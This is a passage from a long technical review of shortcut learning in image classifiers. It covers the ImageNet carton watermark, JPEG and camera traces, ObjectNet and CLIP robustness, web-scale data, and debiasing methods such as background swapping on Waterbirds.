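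Part of the dispute is over what counts as texture. For man-made objects, many of the original texture images showed the same object repeated, such as rows of bottles. Geirhos's team calls this a texture, but each bottle is also a local shape. Their result still describes what older networks did when cues conflicted, but it doesn't show that those networks ignored shape.

### The watermark on the cartons

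In ImageNet's training set, many pictures of cartons have Chinese characters printed across the middle. The characters give the name of a carton factory or a person to contact there. ImageNet's annotators only had to confirm that a picture showed a carton, so the lettering was no reason to reject it.

Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, found that a ResNet-50 used the characters in a watermark to recognise cartons. None of the 50 carton pictures in the validation set has the watermark, and the network classified 48% of them correctly, compared with 76% across all classes. *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (2022) credits earlier work with finding the same shortcut in VGG-16, and notes that carton pictures often also have a web address or a timestamp in the corner.

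To measure the effect, Li's team created ImageNet-W by adding a transparent watermark to every picture in the validation set, repeating the Chinese word for "shortcut". The exact wording didn't matter much, since the networks also responded to characters that differed from the ones in training.

| Model | Accuracy on ImageNet | Change on all classes | Change on cartons | Change in average probability of "carton" |
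|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.1% | −26.7 | +40 | +7.56 |
| ResNet-50 trained on Stylized-ImageNet | 60.1% | −17.3 | +52 | +4.91 |
| ViT-L/16 | 79.6% | −6.2 | +34 | +0.82 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, OpenAI's data | 76.5% | −4.4 | +12 | +0.01 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, LAION-400M | 72.7% | −4.9 | +12 | +0.03 |

The best evidence for the shortcut is that all 19 models in the main comparison recognised cartons better with a watermark, even though it hides part of the object and should make recognition harder. CLIP's gain of 12 percentage points amounts to only six pictures, but chance can't explain gains in every model. LAION also contains watermarked cartons, so collecting pictures on a much larger scale did not remove the bias.

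The drop across all classes is harder to interpret. ResNet-50 lost 26.7 points, but the average probability it gave to "carton" rose by only 7.6 points, so in most of its new mistakes it probably chose some other wrong class. For CLIP, that probability hardly changed. The watermark presumably causes some of the loss by covering the object.

The characters also affect other classes. Bykov, Müller and Höhne (2023), in *Mark My Words*, added random strings in four scripts to 998 pictures and recorded how the class scores of 20 networks changed. Latin letters, Hindi characters and numerals mainly affected classes that naturally contain text, such as "web site" and "book jacket". Chinese characters had a stronger effect and affected classes such as "monitor", "broom", "apron" and "safe". These are all products, so their pictures may have come from similar commercial sites. In GoogLeNet, up to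 285 of the 1,000 class scores were sensitive to the characters.

In the main comparison, the network trained on Stylized-ImageNet had the largest gain on cartons, an example of how removing one shortcut can strengthen another. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) notes that there is still no theory of when this happens.

ImageNet-W is still in use, and Zaigrajew and colleagues adapted it in 2026 to test removing a property from a network's internal description. There may be many less obvious cues like this. In *Statistical Adversaries*, Mandal, Reddy and Malatynski (2026) searched ImageNet for statistical patterns strongly linked to certain labels. They report that these patterns, which nobody planted, can act like triggers planted by an attacker.

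### Traces of the camera and the file

Someone who knew about the carton watermark could see it, but camera and file traces are mostly invisible. JPEG, the usual format for photographs, saves space by discarding fine detail, and a quality setting determines how much. Another setting, chroma subsampling, determines whether the file stores colour at full or reduced resolution. Lenses, sensors and resizing programs also leave faint patterns.

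Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025), in *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, showed that trained networks keep information about how a picture was processed and which camera took it. They trained a linear classifier on the internal descriptions of pictures produced by each of 47 networks, without changing the networks themselves. With CLIP-type models, the classifier could identify a picture's JPEG compression level, out of six, with over 80% accuracy, compared with 17% for guessing. It could also identify the camera's maker, out of nine, more than 20% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. For the camera test, the researchers covered 95% of each picture so that the classifier couldn't infer the camera from the subject.

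They also tested whether the traces interfere with recognition, using 730 pairs of photographs. Each pair showed the same object or scene from the same angle, photographed once with a recent smartphone and once with an older digital camera. Given one photograph, a network had to find its partner among many others. Some networks were almost always right when the wrong candidates came from the same type of camera as the partner. When the wrong candidates came from the same type of camera as the given photograph, the success rate of one of these networks fell below 85%. It sometimes rated a photograph of a different object from the same type of camera as more similar than a photograph of the same object from the other type.

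A network might keep such traces for no particular reason, or because they helped it predict labels during training. Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Shortcuts*, argue for the second explanation. They first measured how strongly JPEG settings and labels are associated in ImageNet, using Cramér's V:

V = √(χ² / (N(k − 1)))

Here N is the number of pictures, k is the number of classes or the number of settings, whichever is smaller, and χ² measures how far the counts differ from those expected if class and setting were unrelated. V is 0 when class and setting are unrelated and 1 when the association is as strong as possible. V was 0.047 for the 1,000-class ImageNet and 0.067 for the full version, often called ImageNet-21k.

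Part of each value is due to chance, because even unrelated classes and settings give a V of about √((number of classes − 1)/N) in a set of N pictures. This is 0.028 for the smaller set and 0.039 for the larger. Subtracting the square of the chance value from the square of the measured one, as with ObjectNet's rooms, leaves about 0.038 and 0.054. The associations are therefore weak but real, and the full ImageNet still has the stronger one.

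In all four architectures that Stojnić's team compared, networks trained on the full ImageNet were also more sensitive to the traces. That fits the team's explanation, but the two collections also differ in size and number of classes, and the training methods differed slightly.

### Tying a compression setting to each class

To isolate the effect of the correlation, Stojnić and colleagues created it themselves. They combined 11 JPEG quality levels with two kinds of chroma subsampling to get 22 settings, and assigned one setting at random to each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. They then recompressed every training picture, using its class's setting with probability p and otherwise one chosen at random from all 22. At p = 20%, a picture has its class's setting 20% + 80%/22 = 23.6% of the time, compared with 4.5% at p = 0.

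They made seven versions of the training set, with p ranging from 0 to 100%, and trained a new ResNet-50 on each. Even at 100%, the setting only narrows the 1,000 classes to the about 45 that share it, so the network still needs the content of the picture to choose among them.

Sensitivity rose with p in two ways. A linear classifier that predicted the JPEG setting from the network's internal description was close to chance when p was 0 and became much more accurate as p increased. The setting also interfered more with recognition. The researchers measured this by classifying each test picture according to the training pictures with the most similar descriptions, once when only training pictures of its own class shared its setting and once when only those of other classes did. The difference in accuracy between the two cases grew with p.

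The effect on accuracy depended on how the test pictures were compressed. On the original validation pictures, weak correlations made no noticeable difference, but strong ones lowered accuracy, which fell further as p rose. When the same pictures were recompressed by the rule used for the training set, the same networks' accuracy rose with p.

This experiment is the clearest demonstration in this subject that a correlation in the training data causes a classifier to rely on it. A random draw decided which compression setting went with which class, so the seven training sets differ systematically only in how strongly setting and class are linked. By contrast, ObjectNet differs from ImageNet in many ways at once, and pasting in a background leaves rough edges. Damage from recompression can't explain the loss of accuracy, because the researchers also recompressed every picture in the p = 0 set.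 The compression setting isn't legitimate context either, since it has nothing to do with what a teapot looks like.

The networks also became better at detecting traces that the experiment had not tied to the labels, such as resizing, the camera's maker and the lens aperture. They had apparently learned to preserve faint pixel-level patterns in general. In a network trained on ordinary ImageNet, information about the JPEG setting builds up in the early layers and then fades in the deeper ones. It keeps increasing through the last layer in a network trained on images whose JPEG setting is strongly correlated with their class. The main results held for two sizes of vision transformer, and when the experiment tied image size, rather than compression, to the class.

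The strong correlations are artificial, however. In this design V is roughly equal to p, so ImageNet's natural association corresponds to a p of about 5%, where accuracy on the original pictures hardly changes. A ResNet-50 trained on unaltered ImageNet still showed some interference. Its accuracy differed by 2.7 percentage points depending on whether the JPEG setting was associated with the right class or with wrong ones, and by 4.2 points for resizing. Stojnić's team reduced these differences by altering the training pictures, for instance by blurring them.

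### Camera settings in LAION

A web collection can have much stronger associations, because photographers choose their equipment to suit the subject. About 40 million pictures in a re-released version of LAION still carry Exif tags, a record of camera settings stored in the file. Stojnić and colleagues sorted the captions into 6,238 topics and found, for example, that pictures of football tend to be taken at longer focal lengths than pictures of plots of land.

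The researchers could not randomly assign cameras to existing photographs, so they drew three subsets of 6.4 million pictures each from this collection. The association between topic and camera settings was stronger than usual in the first subset, natural in the second and weaker than usual in the third, with V values of 0.396, 0.255 and 0.166 respectively. These values aren't directly comparable with ImageNet's, because each category here combines the camera's maker, aperture, exposure and light sensitivity. The researchers then trained a ResNet-50 on each subset with CLIP's method.

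The network trained on the subset with the strongest association was the most affected by camera type and the least accurate on ImageNet. The network trained on the weakest was the most accurate and tended to be the least affected. This supports the JPEG result but is weaker evidence of causation, because selecting pictures by topic and camera can also change what they show. The researchers checked that common topics stayed common in all three subsets, which rules out the simplest form of this problem.

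Generating the training pictures with AI doesn't remove the traces either. Stojnić's team trained a network on pictures made by the image generator Stable Diffusion, all saved with the same JPEG settings. Resizing still shifted the network's accuracy by 6.1 points, somewhat more than for the network trained on real photographs. The generator had presumably learned to reproduce the traces in its own training data.

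### Why random rooms and poses don't help

ObjectNet's app chose the room, camera angle and pose at random, but not the phone or the way the phone saved the picture. Randomizing the room makes p(y|room) = p(y), where y is the object's label, but y can still depend on a camera trace t. Ramos's team showed that this matters in practice with pairs of photographs that had the same object, surroundings and angle. Changing only the type of camera was enough to mislead a network.

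Within ObjectNet, camera traces probably predict the label only weakly, because nearly 6,000 workers contributed photographs and each class mixes many phones. The traces are a larger concern when comparing ObjectNet with ImageNet, whose pictures are mostly several years older and so come from older cameras. If a network learned to associate some of those cameras' traces with particular classes, a phone picture will lack the trace or carry a misleading one, whatever room the object is in. This is unlikely to explain much of a drop of 40 to 45 points, given that the interference measured for ResNet-50 was only a few points, but none of the ObjectNet experiments measured it separately.

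Controlling for these traces would mean choosing the camera at random for each photograph, as the app chose the room. Recompressing a finished collection with random settings, as in the p = 0 version of ImageNet, is easier but less thorough, because it adds new compression on top of any traces already in the picture.

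## What larger and more varied training data changed

In 2019, ResNet-152 correctly identified 29% of ObjectNet's photographs on its first guess. Six years later, a model from Meta reached 88.2%. The models behind this improvement trained on hundreds of millions or billions of web pictures, compared with ImageNet's 1.3 million. Nobody randomized the backgrounds, viewpoints or poses in those pictures, so it isn't obvious why they helped so much.

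### Accuracy on the line

ImageNet models lose accuracy on new kinds of photograph, and their accuracy on ImageNet largely predicts how well they will do. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) tested 204 models on ImageNet's own test pictures and on many altered or newly collected ones. They fitted a line relating the two accuracies for the 78 models trained only on ImageNet and without special measures for robustness. The line accounted for 95% of the variation between models on ObjectNet and practically all of it on ImageNetV2, the repeat collection of ImageNet.

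In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) found similar lines with more than 3,000 models, on tasks that included satellite images and camera-trap photographs. On CIFAR-10, training a model for longer or on more pictures from the same source moved it along the line but not off it. Even methods older than deep learning, such as giving a picture the label of its nearest neighbour in the training set, fell on the same line as modern networks.

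This is surprising because two classifiers with equal scores on familiar pictures can follow quite different rules. If ImageNet models relied on different shortcuts, their ObjectNet scores should scatter. The line suggests that they share most of their weaknesses, which fits the earlier finding that 50 copies of ResNet-50 all lost nearly the same amount on ObjectNet.

Models do not always follow this line, however. Miller's team also tested models that detect tumours in tissue samples, and those with 95% accuracy on samples from familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50% (chance) to 95% on samples from a new hospital. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) show in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that wrong labels combined with irrelevant features can even reverse the relationship, so that models with better scores on familiar data do worse on shifted data. The cow and camel classifiers are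 a simple case of this reversal, because the background rule was more accurate than the shape rule on familiar photographs but less accurate on random backgrounds.

### Measuring accuracy beyond the line

Suppose one model scores 80% on ImageNet and 75% on shifted pictures, and another scores 90% and 76%. The second is more accurate on both, but it loses 14 points where the first loses 5. To separate robustness from general accuracy, Taori's team defined effective robustness, the accuracy on shifted data beyond what the model's accuracy on the original test set would predict:

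ρ(f) = acc_shifted(f) − β(acc_original(f))

Here β is the line fitted to the standard models. The line fits best when each accuracy is converted to log-odds, because a gain from 90% to 95% is harder to achieve than one from 50% to 55%.

Two published results are enough for a rough version of the line for ImageNetV2. AlexNet scored 56.5% on ImageNet and 44.0% on ImageNetV2, and PNASNet-5L scored 82.9% and 72.2%. In log-odds, these points are (0.26, −0.24) and (1.58, 0.95), and the line through them is

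log-odds on ImageNetV2 = 0.91 × log-odds on ImageNet − 0.48

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) report in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* that one version of CLIP, ViT-B/32, scored 63.4% on ImageNet and 56.0% on ImageNetV2. Its ImageNet accuracy has log-odds of 0.55, for which the line predicts log-odds of 0.02 on ImageNetV2, or 50.5% accuracy. CLIP's effective robustness is therefore 56.0 − 50.5 = 5.5 points.

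Most of the methods that Taori's team tested, including many designed to make networks more robust, did little to raise effective robustness, which is a model's accuracy on a new test set such as ObjectNet or ImageNetV2 beyond what its ImageNet accuracy predicts. Training on much more data was the main exception, but it didn't work reliably. On ImageNetV2, a ResNet-152 trained on 11,000 of the full ImageNet's classes had an effective robustness of 2.1 points, and a network trained on a billion Instagram pictures had 1.5. A ResNet-101 trained on 300 million pictures from Google had −0.2. Cutting ImageNet's training set to as little as a thirty-second of its size lowered accuracy but didn't change effective robustness.

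### CLIP leaves the line

In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues at OpenAI (2021) tested CLIP on seven collections of images that differ from ImageNet's, including ObjectNet. With zero-shot classification, CLIP reduced the gap between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy on these collections by up to 75%. Its best version only matched a ResNet-101 on ImageNet itself, so higher general accuracy can't explain the smaller gap.

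Radford's team suggested that a model never trained on ImageNet can't exploit correlations that hold only there, though it can still exploit any that ImageNet shares with the web. They tested this by fitting a simple classifier to CLIP's features using ImageNet's training pictures. Accuracy on ImageNet rose by 9.2 points to 85.4%, but accuracy on ObjectNet fell by 3.8 points, and the average over the shifted collections fell slightly. Among those collections, accuracy clearly rose only on ImageNetV2, whose makers had copied ImageNet's methods.

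Mayilvahanan's results show a similar pattern. Adding ImageNet's training pictures to about 200 million from LAION raised CLIP's ImageNet accuracy from 62.1% to 68.7%, but its ObjectNet accuracy fell slightly, from 44.8% to 44.0%. Much of what a model gains from ImageNet's training set therefore seems to be specific to ImageNet. However, *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) finds that CLIP models fine-tuned on ImageNet lose some robustness but remain much more robust than models trained only on ImageNet.

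### Captions, training objective or pictures

CLIP differed from earlier classifiers in several ways at once. In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) tested five possible causes of its robustness: the number of training pictures, the kind of pictures, the use of captions in training, the use of written class names in testing, and the contrastive loss. This loss rewards the network for matching each picture to its own caption rather than to those of other pictures.

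To isolate the effect of the captions, Fang's team recovered the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags of 463,622 ImageNet training pictures. They trained one network on the pictures and these texts with CLIP's method, and another on the same pictures with ordinary labels. Both had roughly the same effective robustness, far below that of OpenAI's CLIP. When the team started from OpenAI's text network, trained on 400 million captions, accuracy rose but effective robustness did not.

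The second experiment kept the web pictures and removed most of the language. The team started with a network that had learned from 15 million Flickr pictures in YFCC, without their text, by matching altered copies of the same picture. They then fine-tuned it on the 1.7 million of those pictures whose text contained exactly one ImageNet class name. The fine-tuned network scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the shifted collections. CLIP, trained on the same 15 million pictures with full captions, scored 37.9% and 19.9%, and the two had similar effective robustness.

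The other possible explanations also failed. Over a hundred variations in the wording of the class names produced no real gain in robustness, and networks trained on ImageNet with various contrastive losses showed little or none. Fang and colleagues used the earlier experiments with random subsets to rule out the number of pictures, so the remaining explanation was the kind of pictures.

This is convincing evidence about what did not cause CLIP's robustness. However, the CLIP model trained on ImageNet's captions reached only 31.5% accuracy on ImageNet, so comparing it with OpenAI's much more accurate models assumes that the trend line continues as expected. Fang's team also describe the better training data as more diverse, but they did not vary diversity by itself. They compared whole collections, and ImageNet and YFCC differ in many respects.

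All the captioned ImageNet pictures and all of YFCC came from Flickr, so both reflect the habits of people who post there. The difference in robustness between models trained on them must come largely from how the collectors chose among Flickr's pictures. ImageNet's makers searched for named objects and kept the pictures that annotators voted for. That selection probably removed many of the unusual views that would have helped models on ObjectNet. Captions helped indirectly, because they let researchers train on pictures that nobody had sorted into classes.

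### Training pictures that resemble the test

Another possible explanation for CLIP's success is that its training set, collected from the web, is so large that it includes pictures like the ones in the test. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) suggests that this overlap might account for at least part of CLIP's robustness.

Mayilvahanan and colleagues tested this directly in 2023. For each test picture, they used CLIP's measure of similarity to find the most similar picture in ImageNet's training set. They then deleted every LAION picture that was more similar to the test picture than that one, so that LAION was no closer to the test pictures than ImageNet was. They trained a new CLIP model on the remaining pictures.

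| Test set | LAION pictures deleted | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-Sketch (drawings) | 8.3 million | 50.2% | 44.8% |
| ImageNet-R (paintings, sculptures and other renditions) | 5.7 million | 72.9% | 69.5% |
| ImageNetV2 | 0.3 million | 59.7% | 59.8% |
| ObjectNet | 0.3 million | 44.0% | 43.7% |

Look-alikes explain some, but not most, of CLIP's success on drawings. Based on the trend line for ImageNet-trained models, a model with CLIP's ImageNet accuracy should get about 14% of the drawings right, but CLIP still got 44.8%. For ObjectNet, the look-alikes made almost no difference because LAION was hardly more similar to ObjectNet's photographs than ImageNet was.

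However, deleting the look-alikes of a drawing of a dog leaves drawings of cats and chairs in the collection, and a network can also learn how drawings work from these. The same group, Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, therefore removed the whole style in a 2024 follow-up, *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*. They labelled 19,000 LAION pictures by hand as natural, rendition or ambiguous and used most of them to train a classifier to sort the rest. At a strict threshold, at least 7.9% of the pictures were renditions, compared with 0.4% in ImageNet. The 2023 collection, with its look-alikes deleted, still had at least 6.4%.

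A CLIP model trained only on natural pictures, 57 million of them, did noticeably worse on renditions. The team concludes that much of CLIP's apparent ability to generalise to new styles came from training on those styles. The two studies are compatible because CLIP needs training pictures of the same general kind as the test picture, but not a near copy of it.

ObjectNet's photographs count as natural pictures, so this experiment gives little direct evidence about them. An equivalent experiment would remove every photograph of an object in an odd pose or an unexpected room, which is much harder to do with a classifier.

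### Whether ObjectNet has leaked

Training data could also include actual ObjectNet pictures. OpenAI's CLIP avoids this problem because Radford and colleagues collected its training pictures before ObjectNet's appeared. For LAION, direct copies probably had little effect on the score, because the deletion experiment would have removed them and the score hardly changed. Later collections may contain some ObjectNet photographs, with or without their red borders.

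Leaking a few test pictures into the training data can't raise a model's score much. If a model would get 80% of the test pictures right anyway, leaking a random 5% of them raises its score by at most 1 point, because it would have got most of those right without the leak. Raising the score from 80% to 88% would take a leak of 40%. In practice the effect is smaller still. Among the 35 test sets that Radford's team checked for overlap, the largest gain they detected was 0.6 points, on a set where 12.1% of the pictures overlapped.

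A subtler problem is that developers now use ObjectNet to decide how to train models. Bolya and colleagues developed Meta's Perception Encoder by trying a series of changes and tracking the average score on six test sets, including ObjectNet. This favours changes that happen to suit ObjectNet's photographs, although it doesn't tune the model's parameters on them, which the licence forbids. Recht's team found that years of the same practice on ImageNet had done little damage, so the effect is probably small here too.

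### Scores from 29% to 88%

The table shows top-1 accuracy on the 113 classes that ObjectNet shares with ImageNet. All the models listed below ResNet-152 classified pictures by matching them to written class names.

| Model | Training pictures | ImageNet | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 (2016) | 1.3 million | 78.3% | 29% |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 (2021) | 400 million | 63.4% | 44.1% |
| BASIC (2021) | 6.6 billion | 85.7% | 82.3% |
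| SigLIP 2, largest (2025) | 10 billion | 85.0% | 88.0% |
| Perception Encoder, base (2025) | 5.4 billion | 78.4% | 71.9% |
| Perception Encoder, large (2025) | 5.4 billion | 83.5% | 84.7% |
| Perception Encoder, largest (2025) | 5.4 billion | 85.4% | 88.2% |

ResNet-152 and the base version of Perception Encoder are equally accurate on ImageNet, but Perception Encoder is 43 points ahead on ObjectNet. Some of that gap comes from the scoring, since ResNet-152 presumably had to choose among all 1,000 ImageNet labels and Perception Encoder among 113 names. Most of it probably reflects a real difference between the models. In the viewing-time study, where the models saw the same cropped pictures and had the same 50 labels, a larger CLIP model led ResNet-152 by 2 points on ImageNet and 21 on ObjectNet.

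The ImageNet figures cover 1,000 classes, including many breeds of dog, while the ObjectNet figures cover 113 kinds of household object, so the last two rows do not show that ObjectNet has become easier than ImageNet. When Perception Encoder had to choose among all 313 ObjectNet classes, the largest version dropped from 88.2% to 79.0% and the base version from 71.9% to 58.3%.

Papers also differ in how they crop the photographs and match ObjectNet's labels to ImageNet's, so a gap of a few points between their results means little. Radford's team, for example, gained 2.3 points on ObjectNet just by using ObjectNet's class names instead of ImageNet's.

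Model size matters a great deal even when the training pictures are the same. Among the three versions of Perception Encoder, the largest made about a third fewer errors than the base version on ImageNet and less than half as many on ObjectNet. But the two larger versions also take larger pictures as input, 336 and 448 pixels wide instead of 224, which should help most when objects are small. EVA-18B, another large model, gained 1.4 points on ObjectNet and only 0.1 on ImageNet when its input grew from 224 to 336 pixels. The base and large versions of Perception Encoder also learned partly by imitating the largest one, so the three are not independent tests of size.

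Video seems to help as well. After training on pictures, Bolya's team trained its largest model further on 22 million captioned videos, which raised ObjectNet accuracy from 87.1% to 88.2% and ImageNet accuracy by only 0.2 points. The team used AI to write new captions for the videos, but these seem to explain only part of the gain. In a smaller trial with a model still in development, videos with only their original titles and descriptions brought 1.3 points of the total 1.7-point gain on ObjectNet. A more likely reason is that a video often shows an object from several sides, in views that few people would choose for a photograph.

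Models can achieve results of this kind without captions. *DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with 7 billion parameters that learns from pictures alone, without labels or captions. The journal version, published in April 2026, includes ObjectNet among its tests and reports that DINOv3 performs about as well as CLIP-type models on tasks that call for one answer about the whole picture. This supports Fang's conclusion that the pictures matter more than the language.

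### Chat models as classifiers

Most people now encounter image recognition through chat models, which answer questions about pictures in ordinary language. Their accuracy as classifiers is hard to measure. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) traces conflicting results in earlier studies to how researchers ran the tests.

Multiple-choice questions overstate the models' accuracy when the wrong answers are chosen at random, because those are easy to rule out. Accuracy fell by 10% to 15% when the wrong answers were classes that a standard classifier tends to confuse with the right one. Giving the model all 1,000 class names can understate accuracy, because models sometimes answer with a name that isn't on the list, and earlier studies counted such answers as wrong. LLaVA-OneVision gave unlisted names for 27% of the pictures and GPT-4o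 for 5%. Kisel's team replaced each with the listed name closest in meaning, which raised LLaVA-OneVision's accuracy by 10 points and GPT-4o's by 1.

Faulty labels affected GPT-4o's measured accuracy more than that of EVA-02, a leading classifier trained on ImageNet. Researchers relabelled 31,250 ImageNet test pictures from 625 classes. Of these, 38% had more than one correct label and 4% had none. In a further 10%, the original label was wrong. With the new labels, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 76.4% to 82.4%, while EVA-02's stayed at 90%.

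On pictures whose single correct label differed from ImageNet's original label, GPT-4o was right 38% of the time and EVA-02 27%. EVA-02 had presumably learned some of ImageNet's labelling mistakes, which recur in the test set. This dataset bias is in the labels rather than the photographs, and it raises the ImageNet scores of every model trained on ImageNet. The labelling mistakes also complicate the comparison with ObjectNet. If a tenth or more of ImageNet's labels are wrong, a model that has not learned the mistakes will stop improving on ImageNet well short of 100%, and its ObjectNet score can catch up for that reason alone.

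In *How Well Does GPT-4o Understand Vision?* (Ramachandran, Garjani and colleagues, 2026), the systems tested trailed specialised vision models on every task and were better at naming things than at judging their geometry. GPT-4o, which dates from 2024, and the other systems tested are poor guides to current models.

### Fewer biases or more examples

Web collections could have raised ObjectNet scores in two ways. They might be less biased than ImageNet, so that background and pose predict the label less well. Or they might be equally biased but large enough to include many examples of every unusual case.

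Suppose that one in 1,000 photographs of chairs shows the chair lying on its side. ImageNet has about 1,300 pictures per class, so it would include about one such photograph, while a web collection with a million photographs of chairs would include about 1,000. Both collections have the same bias, but a network can learn far more from 1,000 examples than from one.

Having more training pictures can explain why models improve on shifted pictures as they improve on familiar ones, but it can't easily explain how CLIP rose above that trend, because models trained on more pictures from the same source stayed on it. To rise above it, unusual cases probably had to make up a larger share of the training data. This clearly happened with renditions, which grew from about 5,000 pictures in ImageNet (0.4%) to 16 million in LAION (7.9%). None of these studies counted objects in unusual poses or rooms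 like those in ObjectNet, so the same explanation is plausible but untested there.

A larger share of unusual cases weakens a correlation without removing it. CLIP models trained on LAION still recognised cartons better when the image had a watermark and did worse on animals in uncommon places. Web-scale data seems to have made many rare cases common enough to learn while leaving most of the biases in place.

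Combinations of rare conditions remain a problem in datasets of almost any size. If one chair in 1,000 lies on its side and, independently, one in 1,000 is in a bathroom, a million photographs of chairs will include about one chair lying on its side in a bathroom. This may partly explain why the networks Abbas and Deny tested, some of them trained on billions of pictures, still lost accuracy when the researchers combined an unusual pose with an unusual size.

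## Training methods that reduce the reliance

People who train classifiers usually have a fixed training set, and few can collect a billion photographs to dilute a bias. They therefore have to change the pictures in the set, the loss that training minimises, the last layer of the trained network or the type of model. These methods differ in how much the user must know about the bias beforehand and in how much they lower accuracy on ordinary photographs.

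### The Waterbirds test

Researchers compare most of these methods on Waterbirds, a dataset that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. Each picture shows a bird cut from one collection of photographs and pasted onto a landscape from another, and the classifier has to decide whether it is a water bird or a land bird. The background matches the bird in 95% of the 4,795 training pictures. The rest are 184 land birds on water and 56 water birds on land.

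The type of bird and the background together define four groups, and the main measure is worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group with the lowest score. After ordinary training, a ResNet-50 scored 97.3% on average and 60.0% on its worst group. The average can stay high even when one group does badly because Sagawa's team weighted each group by its share of the training set, so a classifier could misclassify every water bird on land and lose only 1.2 points.

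### Swapping the backgrounds

One remedy is to put each object in the training set on a random background, as ObjectNet does in its test set. Xiao and colleagues tried this with ImageNet-9, which has nine broad classes. They trained a ResNet-50 on each of several versions of the pictures and tested it on the others.

| Training pictures | Accuracy on ordinary pictures | On backgrounds of the right class | On random backgrounds |
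|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.0% | 73.8% | 53.6% |
| Pasted onto backgrounds of the right class | 75.0% | 74.4% | 51.4% |
| Pasted onto random backgrounds | 73.2% | 71.3% | 71.5% |
| Objects on black | 54.6% | 47.6% | 35.9% |
| Ordinary, four times as many | 96.3% | 89.9% | 75.6% |

Training on pictures with random backgrounds raised accuracy on such pictures by 18 points (17.3 in the paper's text) and closed the background gap, but it lowered accuracy on ordinary pictures by 12.7 points. Losing useful context probably explains little of that drop, because the network trained on pasted pictures with backgrounds of the right class could still use context, yet it lost 10.9 points. Rough cutting and pasting is the more likely cause, so cleaner outlines might make the drop much smaller.

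Training on images with the backgrounds blacked out worked worse than training on the original images. A network trained only on black backgrounds doesn't learn to ignore real ones. Training on four times as many ordinary photographs helped more on random backgrounds than swapping backgrounds did, but it left the 14-point background gap described earlier.

Background swapping requires knowing that the background is the problem and where the object is in every picture. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (Roder and Schweighofer, 2026) reduces the second requirement with a method called AutoBackSwap. For Waterbirds, people mark the bird in only 287 pictures, on a coarse grid of 16 by 16 squares. A small network learns from these to find the bird in all the others. A second program fills the hole each bird leaves in its background. During training, the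 method resizes, shifts and rotates each bird and pastes it onto a background from a randomly chosen class.

AutoBackSwap works even when the training set has no exceptions. Without the 240 mismatched birds, ordinary training reached a worst-group accuracy of 33.4% and AutoBackSwap reached 92.2%. The next best method reached 79.1%, although it used exact outlines of every bird. Filling the holes with the picture's average colour lowered accuracy by only about 2 points. Marking too little of the bird lowered it far more, presumably because the pieces left in the background still predicted the label.

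These results probably overstate how well the method works, because the Waterbirds test pictures are also made by cutting and pasting. The other two test sets are synthetic. One of them, Spawrious, shows four breeds of dog in six settings. On its hardest version, AutoBackSwap raised worst-group accuracy from 51.3% to 64.3%, but CLIP reached 79.9% without any training on the task. CLIP reached only 31.5% on Waterbirds, and Roder and Schweighofer attribute its success on Spawrious partly to the many dog pictures in its training data. They don't measure whether AutoBackSwap lowers accuracy on pictures with the usual backgrounds. Average accuracy on Waterbirds rose, but half of the test birds are on the wrong background, so the average doesn't isolate pictures with the usual ones.

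Swapping backgrounds can even raise ordinary accuracy in self-supervised learning, where a network learns without labels. The network typically learns to give similar descriptions to two altered copies of the same photograph. Both copies usually show the same background, so the network can take a shortcut and match backgrounds instead of objects. In *Characterizing and Improving the Robustness of Self-Supervised Learning through Background Augmentations*, Ryali, Schwab and Morcos (2021) blocked this shortcut in three ways: replacing some backgrounds with grey, replacing them with random ones, and adding misleading pairs that show different objects on the same background. In the third version, the network has to match a dog on a beach with the same dog in a forest and tell it apart from a different object on the same beach.

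Accuracy on ImageNet rose by 1 to 2 points, and by 4 points for one network when only 1% of the labels were available for the final classifier. The best ResNet-50 reached 76.1%, compared with 76.4% for ordinary training with labels. A program trained without human annotation produced the outlines, so the method required no extra labelling. The same changes brought no gain when the network was trained with labels from the start.

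Pose bias is harder to correct because a cut-out of a chair seen from the front doesn't show its back. Software must either render the chair from a three-dimensional model or invent the hidden side. Madan's experiments, described earlier, suggest that rendered views can help a network recognise new combinations of object and viewpoint. But rendered or generated images can introduce their own biases, just as Stable Diffusion's pictures reproduced camera traces.

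### Blur, colour and camera traces

Randomly changing the colour and sharpness of training images doesn't require anyone to identify a bias in advance. Stojnić and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet with different combinations of these changes and measured how strongly traces left by the camera and file processing affected it. Blurring some of the images made the network less sensitive to compression and resizing, but slightly lowered its ordinary accuracy and had little effect on its sensitivity to the type of camera. Combining blur with random colour changes and conversion to greyscale greatly reduced both kinds of sensitivity.

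The combination also raised accuracy from 34.5% to 37.7% on the renditions in ImageNet-R and from 26.4% to 30.0% on drawings. Reduced reliance on camera traces may not be the main reason, because greyscale and blur also remove colour and fine texture, which drawings often lack.

Their second method targets the traces more directly and works on a network that has already been trained. It adds one linear layer that transforms the network's description of each picture. Training alternates between a classifier, which learns to identify the picture's JPEG setting from the transformed description, and the layer, which learns to hide that setting while keeping the description close to the original. The researchers recompressed ImageNet with settings they chose, so they needed no camera records.

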